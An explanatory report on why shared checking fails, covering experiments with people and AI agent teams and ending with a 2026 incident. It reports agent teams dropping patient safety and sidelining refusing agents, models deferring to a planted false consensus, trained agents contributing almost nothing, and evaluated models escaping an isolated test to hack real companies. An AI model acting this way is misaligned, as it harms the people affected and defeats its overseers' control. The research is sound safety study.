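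Devetag and Ortmann list further conditions that help, including a lower cost of effort, more rounds in which to experiment and, at least in small groups, seeing everyone's choices rather than only the lowest. (Full information made little difference in the original experiments with 14 to 16 people.) They conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. In 2003 the economist Colin Camerer had reviewed much of the same research and called such failure common.

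The disagreement is partly about which experiments resemble ordinary life. Subjects in the starkest versions cannot talk, see little of what the others do and join a large group all at once, whereas people outside the laboratory usually have some of the advantages on Devetag and Ortmann's list. The evidence supports Devetag and Ortmann to the extent that it shows many ways to prevent failure, but it does not show how often organisations use those methods. They also say that research on coordination has paid little attention to whether its results hold outside the laboratory.

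### From students to professional monitors

The students at Texas A&M could earn between about $6 and $35 in a typical two-hour session. That gave them a reason to take the game seriously, but a professional monitor has a contract, a reputation and perhaps a licence at stake. Higher stakes make checking more attractive in all of the models above, but they do not remove the low equilibrium of a weakest-link task.

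A larger difference is what the participants know. Each student had the full payoff table, knew that everyone else had the same one, and learned the group's lowest effort within minutes. Monitors rarely know one another's payoffs, and they may discover that a colleague has been careless only when a fault causes damage, which could take years or never happen. Slow feedback might keep effort high for a time, since monitors wouldn't see a colleague's first lapse and respond by checking less. It would also make trust harder to rebuild, because they wouldn't notice when the colleague improved.

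Group size also limits what we can infer. Effort collapsed most sharply in groups of 14 to 16 people, while two or three organisations checking one system are closer to the fixed pairs, most of which reached the highest effort. This is reassuring only if the same monitors keep working together. Pairs that changed every round did much less well, and a client who regularly replaces its reviewers to keep them independent creates similar conditions.

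Some field studies suggest that the weakest-link pattern also occurs outside the laboratory. Brandts and Cooper cite research on Continental Airlines, where one late flight can hold up gates, crews and connecting passengers. In the 1990s the airline introduced a company-wide bonus for punctuality, and the researchers who studied its recovery think the bonus succeeded partly because it assured employees that colleagues elsewhere would work harder too. The case illustrates the mechanism, but it covers only one company, which was making other changes as well, so the effect of that assurance can't be isolated.

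The laboratory results are therefore better evidence of what raises or lowers effort than of how often people choose a given level of it. Professionals, like students, plausibly find high effort harder to sustain in a large weakest-link group and easier when they can talk to a familiar partner, but there is no comparable reason to expect 72% of them to drop to the minimum effort. The students also only had to pick a number, from which the experimenters calculated the result, whereas a monitor can work hard and still miss the fault. Experiments with human inspectors measure that difficulty directly.

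## Teams of AI agents that leave safety checks to one another

Researchers can observe checking directly in teams of AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, running commands and writing files, while the software around it records each step. Anyone who reads a team's records can see whether an agent tested the finished product, what the test showed and what the team did about it.

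In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, and in the other two a simulated software team built a program. On average, the teams met the business goals better but did worse on ethics. With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent's proposals scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than the team's on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers excluded cases where an agent had refused the task.

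These teams had their own checks. Each coder had to ask a colleague to approve its work. In the consultancy, some agents refused to take part, and the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal. A refusal ends the project when one agent does all the work, but in a team the other agents can continue without the one that refuses.

### One manager and eight coders

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause of the difference. Their standard team has one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager splits the job into eight modules, one for each coder. The coders share a folder of files and can run commands, but they cannot message one another. For comparison, a single agent does the whole job, both with and without two extra sentences telling it that it is responsible for the safety of what it builds. The researchers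 count a remedy as successful if it brings the team's safety score into the range between the two single agents' scores. A team whose instructions stress safety therefore has to match a single agent with similar instructions.

One task is to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents receive 400 labelled patient records, and the researchers test the program on 100 others, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, and the agents know that a missed case is fatal. The safety score is the share of sepsis patients that the program treats, and the agents' safety goal is at least 95%. Their business goal is to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. That budget covers treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, so any program that stays within it will miss at least half the sepsis cases.

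The other software task is to recommend 50 news articles out of 90, half of which are misinformation. The safety goal is to keep misinformation to at most 5% of the list, and the business goal is to reach five million views. These goals conflict too, because most of the articles with high view counts are misinformation. The safety score is the share of the list that is not misinformation, which cannot exceed 90% for a full list because only 45 of the articles are genuine.

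In both tasks, a lower safety score usually allows a better business score, so a team that scores lower on safety has made a different trade-off, not simply a worse program. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's trade-off as the standard because it shows what the model chooses when it has access to the whole problem.

The table shows the single agent's safety score minus the standard team's, in percentage points. Each comparison is based on roughly 30 runs of each arrangement.

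| Model | Sepsis | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, has the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. On sepsis, the programs from its teams missed about 17 more of the 28 patients than those from its single agents. Sonnet 4.6 has almost no gap on sepsis but a clear one on news. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing the model alone or by testing the team on a different task.

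### Testing, finding and fixing

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, which could act at two points. A coder that works only on its own module may never run the complete program, and so never see it send sick patients home. If it does see this, it may treat fixing the problem as someone else's responsibility.

To look for both, they had Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's record in every run and note whether the agent tested the complete program on real data, whether it saw actual harm (such as many missed sepsis cases), and whether it then tried to fix the problem, passed it to someone else or argued that it needed no fixing. Sonnet 4.6 had to quote the record for each yes.

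On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview's teams tested less often than its single agents, found harm less often, and were less likely to fix what they found. Averaged over the five models, some agent found harm in 27% of the standard team's sepsis runs and 7% of its news runs. No agent found harm in any of the news runs by Mythos Preview's standard team. These rates are low for a team of nine. If each agent had the same, independent chance of finding harm, a team rate of 27% would put that chance at only about 3%. But some of the programs had little harm to find. Across the arrangements for which the researchers analysed these records, 31% of sepsis runs produced a program that treated every sepsis patient.

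The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours account for. Suppose, as an invented example, that single agents try to fix harm in 80% of runs and teams in 20%, and that runs with an attempted fix score 30 points higher for single agents and teams alike. The difference in fixing then accounts for 0.6 × 30 = 18 points of the gap. If the full gap is 24 points, fixing accounts for 75% of it, and a gap of 6 points remains when single agents and teams are compared on runs with the same record on fixing.

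Srinivasan and colleagues made this comparison with a regression on 1,054 sepsis runs, adding one behaviour at a time.

| What the comparison holds equal | Single agent's lead over the team, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Model | 24.1 |
| Model and testing | 18.4 |
| Model, testing and finding harm | 16.8 |
| Model, testing, finding harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 |

The lead shrinks by 84%, from 24.1 points to 3.9, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The largest drop comes with the last step, although the amount attributed to each step depends partly on the order in which the researchers added the steps.

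Finding harm is associated with a score 17.6 points lower when testing and fixing are held constant. This makes sense because an agent can only find harm in a program that does harm. Testing is associated with a score 9.6 points higher, and attempting a fix with one 35.8 points higher. A run in which agents tested, found harm and tried to fix it therefore scores about 28 points higher than one in which nobody tested.

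The 84% is an average over models that differ widely. The same calculation gives 79% for Mythos Preview and 56% for Opus 4.7. For Opus 4.6 it gives 118%, which means its teams scored slightly higher than single agents with the same record. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap to explain.

The figure also does not show that more testing and fixing would close 84% of the gap. The researchers randomly assigned runs to a team or a single agent, so the arrangement caused the 24.1-point difference. They did not assign testing or fixing, so something else may have caused both these behaviours and the better scores. For example, clear instructions from a manager might have led to both better modules and more testing. The labels may also be biased, because Sonnet 4.6 had each run's final score when it read the records. This could have made it more likely to label something a real attempt at a fix if the run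 ended well. The researchers told it not to reason backwards from the result, and the required quotations limit how far it could.

On the news task, the same three behaviours account for only 16% of the gap, which shrinks from 12.4 points to 10.4. Srinivasan and colleagues give three reasons: safety scores vary less on this task, more of the variation comes from which model did the work (24%, against 5% on sepsis), and agents found harm much less often. They do not think more runs would change this result, because their estimate of the 2-point reduction is already fairly precise (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.4 points). Testing, finding and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

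Most of the gap on the news task therefore remains when we compare runs with the same results on testing, finding and fixing. Single agents probably made safer design choices from the start, such as filtering out misinformation before ranking the articles. This would fit what Shen and colleagues saw in their records, where agents working on a narrow part of a problem dropped the ethical constraints that applied to the whole. For example, an agent whose module predicts views has little reason to consider whether the articles are true.

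### Why a safety lead worked better than mutual review

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the standard team, including review. In some teams each coder had its own reviewer, in others the coders reviewed one another, and in others the manager reviewed everything. A coder could not finish its module until the reviewer approved it. None of these versions reliably made the teams as safe as the single agent.

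A module can pass review and still contribute to a dangerous program, since the harm may only appear when all eight modules run together. But this can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers were also unreliable when the researchers told them to consider the whole system's behaviour and send back anything that made it less safe. Timing may have contributed, since a reviewer that receives the third module cannot test a program that needs all eight. A reviewer can also only ask for changes to the module it is reviewing, when the cause may lie in another.

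Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably work either. Running the complete program is a best-shot task that any of the nine agents could do, so giving all the coders the same responsibility leaves open which of them should act.

A designated safety lead settles that question. The manager picks one of the eight coders, makes it responsible for the safety of the finished system and lets it change any coder's files. The next table compares this with other arrangements, averaged over the five models. It gives each arrangement's gain in safety score over the standard team and, for the sepsis task, the share of that gain due to testing, finding and fixing.

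| Arrangement | Sepsis gain, in points | Share accounted for | News gain, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |

In Game 1, naming one monitor was enough because finding the fault also stopped it. In these teams, finding a fault and fixing it are separate steps, and most of the sepsis gap disappears only when the comparison includes fixing. The lead's permission to edit any file is therefore probably as important as its title. One of the unreliable arrangements supports this, since its coders had to report safety concerns to a manager that decided what to do but had no tools to edit files.

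The manager writes the specification before dividing up the work. It states what safety requires of the whole system, and every coder receives a copy. Teams with a specification did not test more or find more harm, but Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious in their own modules. The lead and the specification complement each other, because the lead takes charge of the one test that nobody was responsible for, while the specification affects the many small decisions that later tests may not check.

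With both in place, sepsis teams reached the upper end of the single agents' range on all five models. On the news task, they came within a few points of the single agent on every model except Opus 4.6, where they were 8 points behind. The lead alone was less dependable. It raised the sepsis score of Mythos Preview's teams by 79 points but did not improve that of Opus 4.1's teams, and its average gain on the news task was too small to distinguish from chance. The remedies ranked in much the same order in the worst tenth of runs as on average. This matters because an operator may care more about rare bad results than about the mean.

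The researchers also tested an ethics lead in teams that wrote consulting proposals. This agent worked outside the normal chain of delegation and had authority over the rest of the team. With Opus 4.1, adding the ethics lead alone raised the proposals' ethics score above the single agent's. The consultancy agents that Shen and colleagues observed could drop an objector from their emails, but an objector with authority over them is harder to exclude.

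The evidence is narrow because all five models come from one company and all members of each team run on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues point to theoretical work by Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao, which also concludes that giving one agent authority over the outcome prevents diffusion of responsibility. But Naumov and Tao use the term to mean that several agents could each have prevented an outcome, which makes it difficult to assign blame. Their result does not predict whether an agent that would stop a harm when working alone would also stop it in a team.

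### Simulated auditors

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested whether a model works less carefully when it believes that others will check its answer. Each model had to find an identification code by following a chain of three facts through a page of distracting log entries. Every prompt began with a wrong code, labelled as a preliminary guess. The prompt also named zero, one, two, three or five fictitious AI auditors who would evaluate the model's answer and correct any errors. When there were two or more auditors, the prompt added that they had already agreed on the wrong code.

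Three models each did this on 100 texts from each of three collections, under 25 combinations of auditors, for 22,500 runs. The collections only supplied background text, and the models did not have to solve the original tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Background text | No auditor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions for AI assistants | 100 | 96 | 43 | 50 | 53 |
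| Software problems | 100 | 97 | 23 | 30 | 37 |
| Conversations | 98 | 25 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse with two auditors, falling from 97% to 59% on the first collection. With three or five auditors, it recovered only to 76%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong code. It stayed at 100% on two collections and at about 51% on the third, where it had started at 52%.

Shehata and Li call the decline cognitive loafing, but most of it looks more like conformity to a planted answer. When the prompt mentioned one auditor and no agreement, accuracy changed by at most 4 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection. Accuracy collapsed only when the prompt reported that auditors had agreed on the wrong code. With two auditors on the software texts, GPT-5.4 gave that code in 74% of runs. Shehata and Li also conclude that the expected consensus matters,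 rather than the mere presence of auditors.

The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Another model scored it from 1 to 5 for how many of the three facts it cited. On the software texts, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 4.9 with no auditor to 3.4 with two, a much smaller drop than in its accuracy. In many runs, the model apparently gathered much of the evidence but still gave the auditors' answer. On the assistant questions, however, the score was about 1 even when every answer was right, so a lack of written reasoning doesn't show that a model skipped the work.

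Two further results are hard to explain as an attempt to save effort. On two of the three collections, GPT-5.4 did slightly better with five auditors than with two, whereas diffusion of responsibility would predict a further decline. This is weak evidence, because the mix of auditors also changed. The order of the names mattered too. On the assistant questions, GPT-5.4 was right 37% of the time when the prompt listed Claude before GPT and 61% when it listed GPT first, even though the others would supposedly do the same amount of checking in both cases.

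One result does look like lower effort. On the conversation texts, adding a single auditor with no stated opinion cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98% to 25%. The model gave the planted code in only 7% of those runs, and in most it gave neither that code nor the correct answer. It may have left the work to the auditor or misunderstood the prompt.

Shehata and Li's design changes the number of auditors and the reported agreement together. A cleaner experiment would tell the model about five auditors without giving their answer in one condition, and about one auditor who endorses the wrong code in another. It would also measure effort, perhaps by the amount of text the model generates while reasoning.

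Deferring to a group can also be reasonable, since two competent auditors who agree are usually worth listening to. The model's mistake here was to trust the auditors over the logs, which it could read directly.

Sonnet 4.6 was tested in both studies, and its results show that the two problems are separate. It never went along with a false consensus in Shehata and Li's experiment, but teams of Sonnet 4.6 agents still scored 14 points lower than single Sonnet 4.6 agents on the news task.

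### Whether these teams are in an equilibrium

Calling the neglect of the safety test an under-checking equilibrium would require showing that each agent gains by skipping the test, given what the others do. The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams received no reward for checking and had no known reason to save effort. Each run also started afresh, so agents could not learn from earlier runs how their teammates behave.

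Even if we assign the agents payoffs, the volunteer's dilemma fits poorly. Suppose that half of all teams never test the complete program. In the mixed equilibrium, nine agents would leave a check undone that often only if each agent considered running it about 54% as bad as the fault. But an agent can test the sepsis program with a single command, and the fault kills patients, so an agent that gave the patients any serious weight would not consider the test nearly that bad.

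A simpler explanation is that the agents keep to their assigned tasks. The manager hands out eight modules, none of which covers the safety of the whole program. Srinivasan and colleagues note that developers train agents to follow specifications closely, and that an agent can cause harm by going beyond its task. The team's software may add to the problem, because an idle agent becomes active only when it receives a task or a message, and coders in the standard team cannot message one another. A coder that finishes early may therefore never be active when there is a complete program to test.

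But assigned scope does not fully explain the gap either. Telling each of the eight coders that it was responsible for the whole system did not reliably close it.

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing only what a coder believes about its colleagues. The experimenter would tell some coders that another agent will test the complete program, and others that nobody will. A free rider, as in Game 1, would test only in the second case. An agent in Game 2 would test only in the first, and one that just keeps to its task would behave the same way in both. None of the arrangements that Srinivasan and colleagues compared changes this belief alone. The result would affect the choice of remedy, because rewarding agents for checks makes sense if they are free riding, but a clearer assignment is enough if they are only doing as they were told.

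### Agents that learn to contribute little

Payoffs do influence agents when developers train several together by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free riding among the known failures of such training. If the whole team shares one reward, an agent that contributes almost nothing gets as much credit as the rest.

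Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, observed something close to this in ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns working on mathematics problems. One agent plans and monitors progress, the other carries out the steps, and both receive a reward that depends only on the final answer. The researchers measured an agent's contribution by hiding one of its steps from the model and recording how much the prediction of the next step changed.

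Before training, both agents contributed substantially. During training, the influence of the agent that carried out the steps rose slightly, then fell almost to zero. That agent often left its turn blank or repeated what the planner had written. On seven sets of problems, the trained pair averaged 52.0% correct, compared with 55.1% for a single agent trained on its own.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem partly to the training formula, which divides the learning signal from each attempt by its number of turns. If one successful attempt takes two turns and another takes four, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second, so the model learns more strongly from the shorter attempt. Training therefore favours attempts in which one agent does little, because these tend to be shorter.

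The two agents are one model with two sets of instructions. They share every reward, and neither loses anything individually by working, so the idle agent is not free riding in the sense of Game 1. The training formula can make an agent idle even when the agents have no conflict of interest. Agents that look like free riders may therefore need a correction to their training rather than a larger reward.

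Instructions against trivial answers helped only a little, and removing the division by turns reduced the problem but did not end it. The researchers got the best results by also rewarding each step for its influence on the next and training the second agent to discard its earlier work and start again when it had gone wrong. With all these changes, the pair's average rose to 58.4%, above the single agent's.

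Rewarding a monitor for how much its reports influence the next step would be a poor way to train it. A monitor that checks carefully and finds nothing wrong reports that the work is fine, but a monitor that never checked can send the same report. Both reports have the same influence, so both monitors would get the same reward.

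## People who share an inspection task with colleagues or machines

A supervisor of human inspectors also can't tell from a report of "no faults" whether anyone looked. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by making people click on a reading to see it, or move a small window across a picture to see each part, while a computer records what they examine. Researchers can then distinguish how much people look from how many faults they find and how hard they believe they are trying.

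Most of these experiments test for social loafing, which psychologists define as putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. For example, people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too. Loafing is more common when nobody can tell who did what, when a colleague performs well, and when members duplicate each other's work. All three conditions often hold when inspectors check the same thing. The definition doesn't specify a motive, so loafing may or may not be free riding.

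### Two people watching one automated system

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, asked whether a second crew member helps people notice what an automated aid has missed. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes the experiment in detail. In it, 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 alone and the rest in 48 pairs. An aid announced events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone, but missed six of them. The students knew that the instruments were always right.

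Crews missed 1.85 of the six events on average, with no significant difference between pairs and individuals. If each member of a pair had noticed events independently and as often as a person working alone, the pair would have missed only about 0.6. Adding a second person also didn't reduce the opposite error, obeying a wrong instruction from the aid. Warning students about both kinds of error made them less likely to obey wrong instructions but didn't reduce the number of events they missed.

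Skitka did not measure where the students looked, so loafing is only one possible reason for the missing benefit. The co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve during the flights, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A busy co-pilot may have watched the instruments less without relying on the pilot.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured checking behavior directly. The 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data, which took two clicks per diagnosis. Some participants worked alone. Others believed that the person at the next desk was checking the same diagnoses and that the researchers would evaluate only the pair's joint result.

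| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
| --- | --- |
| One person working alone | 112.3 |
| One member of a pair | 84.6 |
| At least one member of the pair | 125.0 |

Each member of a pair checked 25% less than a person working alone, though the two groups reported similar motivation. Pairs made about 50% more checks than one person but covered only 11% more diagnoses, because both members often checked the same ones. The 11% gain could be due to chance, but the experiment had too few participants to reliably detect a real gain of that size. If both members had kept up the solo rate and chosen independently what to check, they would have covered about 137 diagnoses. The automation never failed during the experiment, so the experiment did not directly measure how many faults people found.

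*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments, which added failures for participants to detect and tested individual feedback as a remedy. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks than those working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Their combined result was no better than one person's. Pairs who expected individual feedback afterwards did the same work. Individually, they checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and together they did better than one person.

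Two inspectors usually find more failures than one, even if each finds 25% fewer than they would alone. If one person working alone finds 80% of failures, two partners who each find 60% independently will together find 84%. The benefit disappears only if the lone inspector finds about 89% or more, or if the partners tend to miss the same failures. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. At that rate, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

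### Inspecting one after the other

Hospitals and airports often have people inspect the same item one after the other. For example, a second radiologist reads a scan that a colleague has already read, or a second screener examines a bag that the first has flagged. The organisation can decide whether the second inspector sees the first one's findings.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested both versions using simulated mammograms. Participants searched 320 noisy images for the letter E, which appeared 36 times, and had to ignore the letter F. In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 worked as first or second inspectors without seeing each other's marks. The paired inspectors searched for as long, covered as much of each image and reported as much effort as those working alone.

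| | Area searched | Targets found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person working alone | 89% | 40% |
| First inspector | 89% | 50% |
| Second inspector | 87% | 46% |
| Pair combined | 98% | 71% |

The three kinds of individual differed in how many targets they found, but this could be due to chance. Pairs clearly found more than one person did. Their advantage is close to what independent inspectors with these detection rates would achieve. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 against 1.6 over the whole session, and spent about twice as much time on each image. The experiment did not include individuals who searched for twice as long, so some of the advantage may come from the extra time rather than the second person.

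In the second experiment, the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks. They searched for less time than the first inspectors, found a similar number of targets and raised fewer false alarms. Showing the marks therefore reduced the second inspectors' effort, but pairs still found more targets than individuals. A hospital short of radiologists might reasonably accept this reduction to save time.

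Cymek and Dietrich Manzey had seen the same pattern in 2022 in a simulated chemical plant. The second inspector made less effort only when they could see the first inspector's results, and did not use the saved effort for the other tasks. Pairs again found more defects than individuals.

Evidence from real mammography is mixed. Cymek cites studies in which two readers found slightly more cancers than one, another that found no difference, and one in which the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. None measured effort, so the second reader's benefit could be small because of loafing or because both readers found the same scans difficult.

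### Inspecting after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the first inspector with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for 96 defects. The pictures were blurred at first, like the simulated mammograms, and the students had to uncover them piece by piece with the mouse. One group worked alone. The other received pictures on which the robot had apparently marked the defects, although the researchers had placed the marks themselves. Every defect in the first 240 pictures was marked, but five in the last 80 were not.

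Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each picture and spent similar amounts of time on it. Both said they had tried hard, done well and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot looked at the defects with less attention. A supervisor would not have detected this difference by checking their time records or asking them about their effort.

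The evidence for this difference is modest. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test of the same result gives about 0.07. The participants were also students who took part for course credit, and professional inspectors might behave differently.

Even with the lower attention, robot and human together found about 94 of the 96 defects, or 98%, assuming the students left the correct marks in place. Students working alone found about 80% over the whole session. The second check reduced the robot's five misses to 1.7, but a student as attentive as those working alone would have reduced them to 0.8.

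### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

The robot missed about 5% of the defects. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have modelled how a human reviewer's incentives change as such errors become rarer. They conclude that the more reliable the AI is, the more a firm must pay to keep its reviewers checking. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) restates and generalises their model.

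Suppose an AI system drafts an answer that is wrong with probability p. A reviewer can accept the draft without reading it or check it, which costs the reviewer effort worth $2 and corrects 80% of wrong answers. The firm cannot observe the effort, so it pays R for each final answer that is correct. A reviewer who accepts every draft expects R(1 − p). One who checks expects R(1 − 0.2p) − 2, because only a fifth of the errors remain. Checking is worthwhile when

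0.8pR ≥ 2, that is, when R ≥ 2.5/p.

Now suppose each wrong answer that gets through costs the firm $1,000.

| AI error rate | Average loss that a check prevents | Pay needed per correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $80 | $25 |
| 1% | $8 | $250 |
| 0.1% | $0.80 | $2,500 |

At a 10% error rate, the firm gains by paying for checks. At 1%, a check still prevents $8 of losses for $2 of effort, but the firm would have to pay almost $250 per answer to get the reviewer to make it, so it does better to use the AI alone and lose an average of $10 per answer. At 0.1%, a check isn't worth the $2 of effort, even if the firm could watch the reviewer make it. Reviewers stop checking at both 1% and 0.1%, but this is a failure of incentives only at 1%.

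Under-checking is stable here for a simpler reason than in Game 1, where a free rider would start checking if its partner stopped. The AI does not respond to the reviewer, so a reviewer who gains by accepting every draft will keep gaining unless the pay or the error rate changes.

Yin and colleagues prove that if a reviewer is indifferent to risk and is paid an amount that rises linearly with accuracy, the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Under any scheme that rewards accuracy alone, including bonuses for overall accuracy, random spot checks and comparisons with other reviewers, required pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero, although it may grow more slowly. They propose paying reviewers for finding planted faults, so that the incentive depends on how often the firm plants a fault and not on how often the AI fails.

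The cost is so high because the firm pays mostly for answers that the AI would have got right anyway. If the firm could confirm each correction and pay only for those, a $250 reward would cost an average of $2 per answer at the 1% error rate, because a reviewer who checks corrects 0.8% of answers. But the reviewer would then be paid only about once every 125 answers, and most people would want extra pay for accepting that uncertainty.

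Wharton suggests that firms facing the paradox may delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It also recommends systems whose weak points people can predict. Suppose all the errors of the 1% system in the example fall in a tenth of the answers, and the reviewer can tell which tenth. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so $25 is enough to get those answers checked, and the reviewer can ignore the rest. Susan Athey and co-authors had earlier reached a related conclusion with a different model. According to Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, a better AI sometimes harms a firm by reducing human effort, and leaving the decision to a person can be worthwhile because it makes that person pay attention.

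The experiments above do not test the contracting model directly, because participants received course credit or a fixed payment and lost nothing by missing a fault. Anyone who cared only about money and effort would have accepted everything immediately, but participants uncovered around 90% of each picture for an hour or more. Professional pride, curiosity or wanting to be a good participant can evidently keep people checking a lot without pay for accuracy, so the sums in the table are too pessimistic for people with such motives.

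*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports an experiment, run with a recruitment firm, in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés with AI assistance. Dell'Acqua's theory was that a more accurate AI can lead to worse joint results, because people put in less effort when working with it. Recruiters given a weaker AI relied on it less, according to Harvard's D3 research institute. This supports the link between AI quality and human attention in a professional setting, although recruiters judge candidates and rarely have a definite fault to find.

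### Free riding, trust, fatigue and rare faults

Tired inspectors also check less, but fatigue cannot explain why people in pairs checked less than people working alone in the 2016 chemical-plant experiment. Both groups did the same three tasks for the same length of time. Over the session, checking rose slightly among people working alone and fell slightly among people in pairs.

The best evidence for free riding comes from the 2018 experiments on feedback. The pairs had the same automation and the same kind of partner, and differed only in whether they expected the researchers to evaluate them individually. Expecting individual feedback brought checking back to about the solo level. It should have made little difference if the pairs had checked less purely because they trusted the automation or their partner. The result does not prove that anyone calculated the benefit of a partner's work,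 since people may try harder when someone will see their results.

Inspectors' effort also depends on how much they trust their partner, particularly when they can see how good the partner is. Cymek describes an experiment on checking documents in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable. In another experiment, on ultrasound images of copper parts, researchers told some second inspectors that their partner was highly experienced. The partner found only 66% of the flaws. The inspectors who were told about the partner's experience found as many flaws as those who were not, apparently because they judged the partner by the work they saw.

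Such trust can be justified, because a second check finds less after a good first one. The same reasoning applies in Game 1, so an inspector who checks less after a reliable colleague could be free riding, avoiding pointless effort, or both. One can tell which by asking whether someone who bore the entire loss from a missed fault would cut back as much, but no experiment here made participants bear the entire loss.

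People who work without a human partner also check less when a machine helps them. In another experiment in her NASA report, Skitka gave one group of students the automated aid and had another do the same task without it. On the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 and those without it missed 0.2. Over all 100 events, however, the group with the aid gave more correct responses, 89 against 84. Students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility missed more events, and so did those who thought it made them more accurate. Both correlations were 0.44, so they do not show whether diffusion of responsibility or trust caused the misses.

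If trust were the main cause, people should check reliable machines least. The research reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* mostly supports this prediction, including one study in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. But in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants monitored several displays at once that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable, and they detected failures about equally well on each. They also divided their attention fairly evenly between the displays, perhaps because they judged the system as a whole. A higher workload made detection worse.

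Rare faults are harder to find, even for people inspecting without a partner or a machine. Researchers who study visual search call this the low-prevalence effect, and it offers another explanation for the circuit-board result. In the first 240 pictures, students working alone had to find 72 defects themselves, while the robot had already marked every defect shown to the students who worked after it. By the last 80 pictures, the students working alone had more practice and more reason to expect a defect, which could explain why they found more in the same time.

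A third group of students, working alone on boards with only the five late defects, could separate the explanations. If they also found about 3.3, rarity would be enough to explain the result, while a figure near 4.2 would point to the robot's presence as the cause. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Individual feedback can restore effort that people have withheld, but it may do little for people who are already searching and no longer expect to find anything. Airport X-ray machines address this by inserting fake threats into the images of real bags, so that screeners see more of what they are looking for.

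## The 2026 cyber evaluations that four AI companies ran with one contractor

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows in advance how many faults there are to find. In 2026, a fault went unnoticed for months in tests that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google ran with the same contractor, Irregular. The tests measured how well AI models could hack. The machines running them should have had no internet connection, but they did, and some of the models used it to break into real companies' systems.

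Investors valued Irregular, a security firm based in Tel Aviv, at $450 million in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of secret information on a simulated network and the model tries to break in and retrieve it. Developers switch off the safeguards that normally stop a model from hacking so they can measure what it can do. The safety of everyone outside the test then depends on the barrier between the test machines and the internet.

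### How the models reached real systems

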